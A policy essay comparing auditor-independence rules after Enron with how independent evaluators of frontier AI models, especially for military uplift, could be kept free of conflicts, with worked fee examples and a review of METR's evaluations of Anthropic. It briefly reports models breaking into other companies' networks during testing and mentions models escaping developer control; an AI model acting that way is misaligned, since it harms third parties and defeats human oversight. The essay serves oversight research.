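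Barring developers that assess themselves from selling to the military would be far more disruptive than the auditor rules, because it would exclude all the leading developers. DW reported that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven technology companies in May 2026 for its classified networks, but several of them are better known for chips or cloud computing than for training the most capable models. Such a disruptive rule needs stronger evidence than the studies of auditor fees provide.

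### Measuring military uplift

Accountants argue about how to apply their rules, but they do have rules. Nobody has agreed on how to measure military uplift. Suppose a group of officers produces 10 usable strike plans a day unaided and 25 with a model:

uplift = (25 − 10) ÷ 10 = 150 percent

The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide which tasks to test, which officers to use, what counts as a usable plan, and whether a result of 150 percent is alarming.

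Developers have not settled such questions even for the dangers they do test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks differ in how they define risk levels and how often they require tests. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) found that the frameworks list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a grave danger but lack specific, verifiable ways to measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated frameworks on whether they explained their omissions, and gave one a zero because it left out chemical and nuclear risks without giving a reason.

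Some researchers have begun developing military tests for AI models. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes a list of capabilities to measure, including recognizing targets in cluttered surroundings and coordinating autonomous vehicles under attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) offers a way to compare the legal and moral risks of models' targeting decisions in simulated operations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes experiments in which models played national leaders and all of them escalated the conflict early. It concludes that no current method can verify whether a model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

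Most of this work measures how a model behaves, not how much it helps its user. A model that refused to help strike any unlawful target could still let an army plan lawful strikes several times faster.

Brundage and colleagues partly address the lack of standards by suggesting that an evaluator can check a developer against its own policies and public claims. But this only works if the developer has claimed something worth checking. The main safety frameworks set no threshold for conventional military uplift, so an evaluator would have little to compare its results with.

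Vague standards make independence more important because they give evaluators more room to serve their own interests. They also make bias harder to prove, since two honest experts might disagree about whether a faster planning staff is dangerous. The lack of clear standards therefore does not invalidate the comparison with auditors, but independent evaluators will achieve little until someone decides what they should measure.

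### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that developers have taken over the choice of risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. They think this choice belongs to the public and its representatives, because it amounts to deciding how many deaths are acceptable. This objection is more basic than one about developers' test methods.

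Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers also set numerical targets for safety equipment. At the strictest standard level, a system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast these figures with the promises of developers, who say a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining the catastrophe.

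They also argue that general capability tests can't replace military testing. A model's score on puzzles is poor evidence that it can identify targets in a war zone. Regulators likewise certify an aircraft design for particular conditions. They also doubt that these models can handle situations unlike their training data. Models have improved since April 2025, which weakens this objection, but the argument about thresholds does not depend on it.

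A developer that sets its own threshold resembles a company that writes its own accounting rules. If the threshold is too lax, an independent evaluator would not fix the problem by faithfully checking whether the developer had met it. The auditor independence rules are an incomplete precedent because they assume that someone other than the company has already written reasonable accounting standards.

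Developers reply that they know their models best, and the Pentagon seems to agree. In announcing the 2025 agreements, its AI office (CDAO, 2025) praised the companies for pioneering work on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues, who favor outside audits, accept that evaluators are at a disadvantage. Evaluators often have only days or weeks, far less computing power than the developer, and little or no access to a model's inner workings or training data.

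Khlaaf questioned whether companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to design safeguards, pointing out to The Intercept that both had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing. The incidents show that knowing a model well is not enough to control it. But the public learned of them because the developers disclosed them, which is slight evidence of the developers' honesty.

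Enron's managers knew their business better than any auditor could, so it made sense for them to prepare the accounts, but that didn't justify skipping the audit. Developers' knowledge of their models likewise supports letting them make the first assessment and giving evaluators much deeper access. That knowledge is also limited when the military uses a model, because the developer may never see what soldiers ask it to do.

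### Checking secret evidence

Much of the evidence on military uplift is secret. Khlaaf and Myers West note that developers keep their methods confidential and the military classifies how it uses the models. Toh and Ayoub add that Congress and the public often can't find out which systems the Pentagon is adopting or how well they work. They also question whether the Pentagon gets enough data from its suppliers to monitor the systems itself.

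Auditing offers a fairly good answer to part of this problem. Auditors routinely read confidential records and publish only an opinion, which investors rely on without seeing the records. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having a few evaluators work in the developer's offices and publishing a summary without the sensitive details. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out software that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems not in real use.

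Military secrecy creates problems for evaluators that company secrecy does not. The government grants security clearances, so it could keep out an evaluator it disliked. Investors may eventually discover false accounts when the money is missing, but evidence that a model made a war deadlier could stay classified for decades.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States. They found that government bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, and mistakes could seriously harm outsiders. In aviation, for example, public officials help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it, whereas private auditors do most of this for radio equipment, under government supervision. They conclude that governments should take a direct part in the most safety-critical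 tests of AI models, which might require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction.

The comparison shows who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure who does it best. It also covers only civilian uses, where a government testing a product such as a passenger aircraft does not usually plan to use it in war.

### When the government is also the customer

The SEC gained nothing when Andersen approved Enron's accounts, but the US government buys AI models for war, writes the rules for the companies that make them, and tests some of the models itself. It can also blacklist a supplier, as it did Anthropic.

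A government evaluator might overlook a model's dangers because generals want the model, or exaggerate them because officials are angry with the developer. The auditor rules offer little help with either bias, because Congress wrote them to separate auditors from clients and had no need to separate the regulator from a buyer.

The Pentagon has its own precedent for separating testing from buying. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation so that people outside the program buying a weapon would judge whether it worked. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025 that independent assessment had always been a core requirement for military systems, and that the Pentagon had recently cut this office's size in half. The cut shows that the buyer's leaders can weaken the separation when they want to move faster.

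### Four imagined developers

Four hypothetical companies train equally capable models. In each company's tests, a small military staff using its model plans an air campaign in one day instead of seven.

Alder sells to the military and assesses its own models. It has an incentive to call the sevenfold speed-up a modest risk, and nobody outside the company can contradict it. If Alder gave up its defense contracts, it would lose one motive for playing down the danger, but it would still want to release the model to everyone else.

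**Birch assesses its own models but does not sell to the military.** It would therefore comply with a rule that only separated defense sales from risk judgments. But Birch also wants to release its model, and it may hope for a defense contract later. It might even exaggerate the military danger to embarrass rivals that have such contracts. Birch is somewhat more believable than Alder on military risk, but outsiders are no better able to check its reports.

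**Cedar sells to the military and pays an outside evaluator.** This evaluator is in Andersen's position. Cedar can replace it, deny it access to the next model, or hire it to design safeguards that it will later test. The rules written after Enron fit this case best. They would apply to what the evaluator sells to Cedar and leave Cedar free to sell to the military. The evaluator's other customers matter too, because an evaluator that also advised the Pentagon might hesitate to report a danger that could delay a Pentagon purchase.

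Dogwood sells to the military, and a government body assesses its models. The body takes no money from Dogwood, so it doesn't have Andersen's conflict of interest. But if it belongs to the Pentagon, or answers to officials who want the model, the buyer is in effect judging its own purchase. The assessor needs a budget and staff that the buyer cannot control. PCAOB members have been replaced repeatedly, which suggests that such independence is hard to preserve even when the government isn't buying anything.

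## What each audit rule would require of an AI developer

Cedar is the imagined developer that sells to the military and pays an outside evaluator. If it had to follow rules like those for auditors, someone would have to decide what else the evaluator may sell to Cedar, who hires the evaluator, where its staff may work next, how long they may keep evaluating Cedar, and who checks their work. Several groups have drafted such rules for AI evaluators, but mostly with other dangers in mind, so applying them to military risk takes some extrapolation.

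### The main proposals

In 2022, Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and argued for learning from them. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. Accountability also depends heavily on the system around the audit, including who may do it and what has to happen afterwards.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. At level 1, roughly the best that evaluators do now, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level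 4, an auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

In a level 1 audit, the auditor could report how well one model plans an air campaign, but would have to take the developer's word that the Pentagon was getting the same model.

Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold shares in the developer and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing, avoid depending on any one client and never accept pay that depends on the results. They concede that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring more work. They called for progress toward other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.

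The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers deliberate misuse, faulty behavior, stolen models and social harms such as addiction. An army's lawful use of a model fits none of these categories, although the group does want governments to require audits when buying AI for defense.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The standard forbids pay that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer.

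*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in it. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but nothing expressly stops a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

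An accountant in that position would fail the SEC's general test, because no reasonable investor who knew the facts would think the accountant impartial. Evaluators could fix most of these problems by copying the accountants' rules on relatives and former employers. Bak-Coleman also complains that an evaluator may judge a developer leniently in order to be invited back, a problem that is much harder to fix with a disclosure form.

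*Frontier AI Auditing* has several coauthors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and so have an interest in the rules it proposes. This is hard to avoid when there are so few experts, and the proposed rules are stricter than current practice. But the accountants' record of regulating themselves before Enron is a reason for caution.

### What the evaluator may sell

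A version of the consulting ban would bar Cedar's evaluator from building the safeguards it later tests, running Cedar's internal testing program or lending Cedar a temporary head of safety. It would also bar the evaluator from acting as Cedar's advocate by helping to write a bid for a defense contract.

Advice is harder to regulate. An evaluator that finds a way around a model's safeguards should tell the developer, and should probably explain how it works. If the evaluator then designs the repair, it has a stake in judging that repair to be good. Andersen's advice on Chewco raised the same problem, and the auditor rules never fully solved it. A rule for AI might let evaluators report and explain faults but leave the repairs to someone else.

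Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in a company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. It names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses. Accenture also sells technology services to the US military. The SEC wouldn't let an accounting firm audit a company it had that kind of partnership with. Accenture may still do careful work, but a rule limited to equity and dependence would not cover this conflict.

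An article in Tech Policy Press describes many small evaluators as vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies whose products they assess. Banning evaluators from selling other services to those companies would remove some of their income, and a small evaluator might not survive without it.

### Separating judges from sellers inside the company

Most judgments of military risk will start with the developer's own staff, and rules about outside evaluators wouldn't cover them. The closest precedent is the SEC's 2003 rule against paying audit partners for selling other services to their audit clients. A developer could follow it by not having the people who test for military uplift report to the head of government sales, and by not tying their bonuses to defense contracts.

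Shares weaken this separation. If a tester owns $2 million of the company's shares, and defense sales account for 1 percent of its value, her stake in those sales is:

$2,000,000 × 0.01 = $20,000

That is a small part of what she stands to gain from the company's success, and changing whom she reports to cannot remove her financial interest. The developer could pay its testers entirely in cash, but it would then struggle to hire them away from teams that get shares.

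A proposal published in *Lawfare* would model developers' internal safety teams on independent government agencies, whose heads the president traditionally could not dismiss at will. A developer could imitate this by giving its head of safety a fixed term and letting only the board dismiss her, for stated reasons. The Supreme Court ruling that ended similar protection for PCAOB members concerned the president's powers, so it does not apply to a private company. The greater weakness is that a board eager for a defense contract could change the terms of the job.

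Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest borrowing a different practice, internal audit. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to the board, and they check whether the company's controls work. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, because an in-house team can see secrets with less risk of leaks and outsiders are more credible.

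An audit can examine the model, the technical systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest. Audits of decisions are cheaper and stay current longer. For military risk, an internal auditor could check whether anyone had softened a test result after the sales team saw it, which requires no agreed measure of uplift.

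The EU's code of practice already calls for developers to assign responsibility for this kind of checking and report the results to their boards. But if American auditor rules applied, Cedar could not also hire its outside evaluator to do this internal work, so it would need two qualified organizations in a field that has few.

### Who hires the evaluator

After Enron, Congress gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor. At Cedar, a committee of directors with no other income from the company would choose the evaluator, agree on its fee and receive its full report before the executives could edit it. Brundage and colleagues likewise want boards to see unredacted reports.

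Developers currently choose their evaluators and set most of the terms. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

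Independent directors would be an improvement, but they may know little about weapons, and those with that expertise often have military ties. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board and its safety committee. He would understand a report on military uplift far better than most directors, but outsiders might wonder whether he would see it as a warning or a selling point. Directors would also need security clearances to read about classified uses, and, like Enron's directors, they would want the company to do well.

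### Waiting periods

The one-year wait in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers auditors who move to a client. For AI, the rule would have to cover people who move between the evaluator, the developer and the military buyer, including Pentagon officials who decide whether Cedar's model is fit to use.

The Procurement Integrity Act already bars certain officials from taking pay from a contractor for a year after working on one of its contracts worth more than $10 million, but no similar law covers evaluators.

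Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions between developers and auditors, but they worry that long ones would exclude too many experts. As a compromise, someone who has recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task on an audit without leading it. This seems sensible if the lead auditor can judge the specialist's work. Brundage and colleagues admit that a lead auditor might act as a front for a subcontractor who does everything, and suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings could help.

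A waiting period also doesn't cover people who hold both jobs at once. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Whoever writes a rule for AI would need to decide whether someone in that position may help judge military risk.

### Rotation

The lead partner on a US audit must step down after five years. Five years is a long time in AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so over five years a lead evaluator might assess:

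5 × 365 ÷ 110 ≈ 17 major models

An audit partner signs five annual opinions over a five-year term. A term of two or three years might suit a lead AI evaluator better, especially because knowledge of old models quickly loses value. Replacing the lead evaluator is easy if the organization has a second person who can do the job.

Replacing the whole organization would be much harder. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if a rule forced each company to change evaluators, the same few organizations might swap clients. Still, some useful assessments need few people. METR's largest study of Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or around half a year of one person's work. Roughly a dozen full-time staff could do four such studies a year for each of five developers. The shortage of evaluators is worse for military uplift because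 they would also need people who understand military planning and have clearances.

### Inspecting the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an evaluator's accreditation.

PCAOB inspectors check audits against detailed standards, but AI has no comparable standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR is therefore wary of talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control. The same is true of military uplift. A new inspectorate could start with AEF-1, but the PCAOB's experience with the accountants' own standards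 suggests that a temporary arrangement could last longer than intended.

It may be simpler for the government to do the evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that with only about five leading developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. An inspection board also makes more sense for hundreds of accounting firms than for six evaluators.

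The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require large developers to undergo third-party audits and let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards, according to a Q&A from one of its sponsors. A section-by-section summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls the auditors "independent verification organizations".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results, which is already a condition for auditors. The government could block a model only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control, so it couldn't block one over a finding about conventional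 military uplift.

The SAFE AI Act would rely more on the government. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the act's outline on November 19, with two Democrats and one Republican as sponsors. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties and let the government stop a model in an emergency. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. As of December 4 it was a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

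Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for fees or for permission to return, but they would answer to the government, which is one of the developer's customers. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would at least be outside the Pentagon.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing so far to a real test of these ideas. They covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research, not military uplift, but they show what an outside evaluator can do when a developer cooperates.

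The first review covered a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to correct the public version, much as an auditor who finds errors proposes adjustments.

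From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff worked at Anthropic on a larger study. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training, computing power and models that the company had not released, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

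METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was real "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called a factor above 2 plausible, though it thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

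The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but auditors must judge whether accounts present a company fairly as well as whether each sentence is true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a securities filing on November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

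METR reached these critical findings without a fee, and its dependence on Anthropic is zero percent by the accountants' measure. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit from developers.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes flatly that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a building with people who work for those companies. Gyges thinks accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That depends on the tie, since accounting rules cover marriages and shareholdings more clearly than friendships. METR's published criticisms are also some evidence that it is not subservient to Anthropic.

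Gyges's point about power is stronger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But a bank can't remove those supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic could redact any private information from METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

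If a client withholds records, which auditors call a scope limitation, the auditor must qualify its opinion or, if the gap is serious enough, decline to give one. The SEC generally won't accept the accounts in either case, so a public company has a strong reason to hand over the records. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to borrow from this practice by drawing unfavorable conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

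METR had seen the redacted evidence at Anthropic, though its readers had not, so the redactions weren't a scope limitation in this sense. An auditor would call them ordinary client confidentiality. Anthropic's right to decline individual requests came closer to being one, although METR said the access exceeded its expectations. METR never asked to try the unreleased models.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem in AI evaluation than in accounting. Investors can't see a company's records, but they know which standards its auditor had to follow, and PCAOB inspectors can later read the auditor's working papers. AI evaluation has no settled standards, and nobody inspects METR, which acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

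Classified evidence would make each of these problems worse:

- An evaluator without clearance could not see how the military used a model. That would be a true scope limitation, and an honest evaluator would have to decline to give an opinion on military uplift.
- An evaluator with clearance might not be free to reveal that anything was missing, because the fact that a model can do a certain job could itself be secret. Readers might then take an incomplete report for a complete one.
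- Anyone inspecting the evaluator would need clearance too.

An evaluator with security clearance could report in full to the congressional committees that oversee the Pentagon and publish only a statement of what it was able to examine. At a minimum, this would let someone who isn't buying or selling the model see the evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator earns $20 million a year. One developer, which has $300 million a year in military sales, pays $8 million of that. The $8 million consists of $5 million for evaluations, $2 million for building safeguards and $1 million for help with a defense bid.

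The developer's share of the evaluator's income is:

$8 million ÷ $20 million = 40 percent

This is far above the accountants' 15 percent threshold. After two years, the evaluator would have to consider having an outsider review its report before publication. After five, it would normally have to give up the client. To keep the $8 million and get down to 15 percent, it would need a total income of:

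$8 million ÷ 0.15 ≈ $53 million

It would therefore need about $45 million from other clients, nearly four times what they pay now.

Service limits would end the work on safeguards and the defense bid. The evaluator would no longer be testing its own designs or helping to win the contract, but it would still be well over the threshold:

$5 million ÷ $17 million ≈ 29 percent

If the evaluator's other clients still paid $12 million, it could accept only about $2.1 million from this developer and stay within the 15 percent limit. It would have to cut the evaluations by more than half, and a shallow evaluation by an independent organization could be worse than a thorough one by an organization that depends on the developer's fees.

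Partner rotation would replace the lead evaluator after five years, but the fee rule would normally have removed the whole evaluation organization by then. Rotation would matter only if a regulator let the organization stay, perhaps because no one else could do the job. The new lead evaluator would then inherit a client worth $5 million a year.

| Source of pressure | Before the rules | After the rules |
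|---|---|---|
| Income from the developer | 40 percent | 29 percent, normally for five years at most |
| Testing safeguards it built | Yes | No |
| Helping the developer win defense work | Yes | No |
| Time under one lead evaluator | No limit | Five years |
| Developer can switch evaluators or withhold access | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's defense sales | $300 million | $300 million |

All three rules would treat the evaluator the same way if the developer did not have its $300 million a year in defense sales. Yet those sales affect how hard the developer might push for a favorable report. If an unfavorable report had a one in ten chance of costing it those sales, its expected loss would be $30 million a year, six times what it pays for evaluations.

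Independent directors might resist the temptation to replace an evaluator that criticized the developer. A central fund that assigned evaluators, as in the Gujarat trial, would stop the developer from choosing its own. The developer would still decide how much to show the evaluator, unless a law guaranteed access. It would also still have $300 million in sales to protect when it wrote its own assessment.
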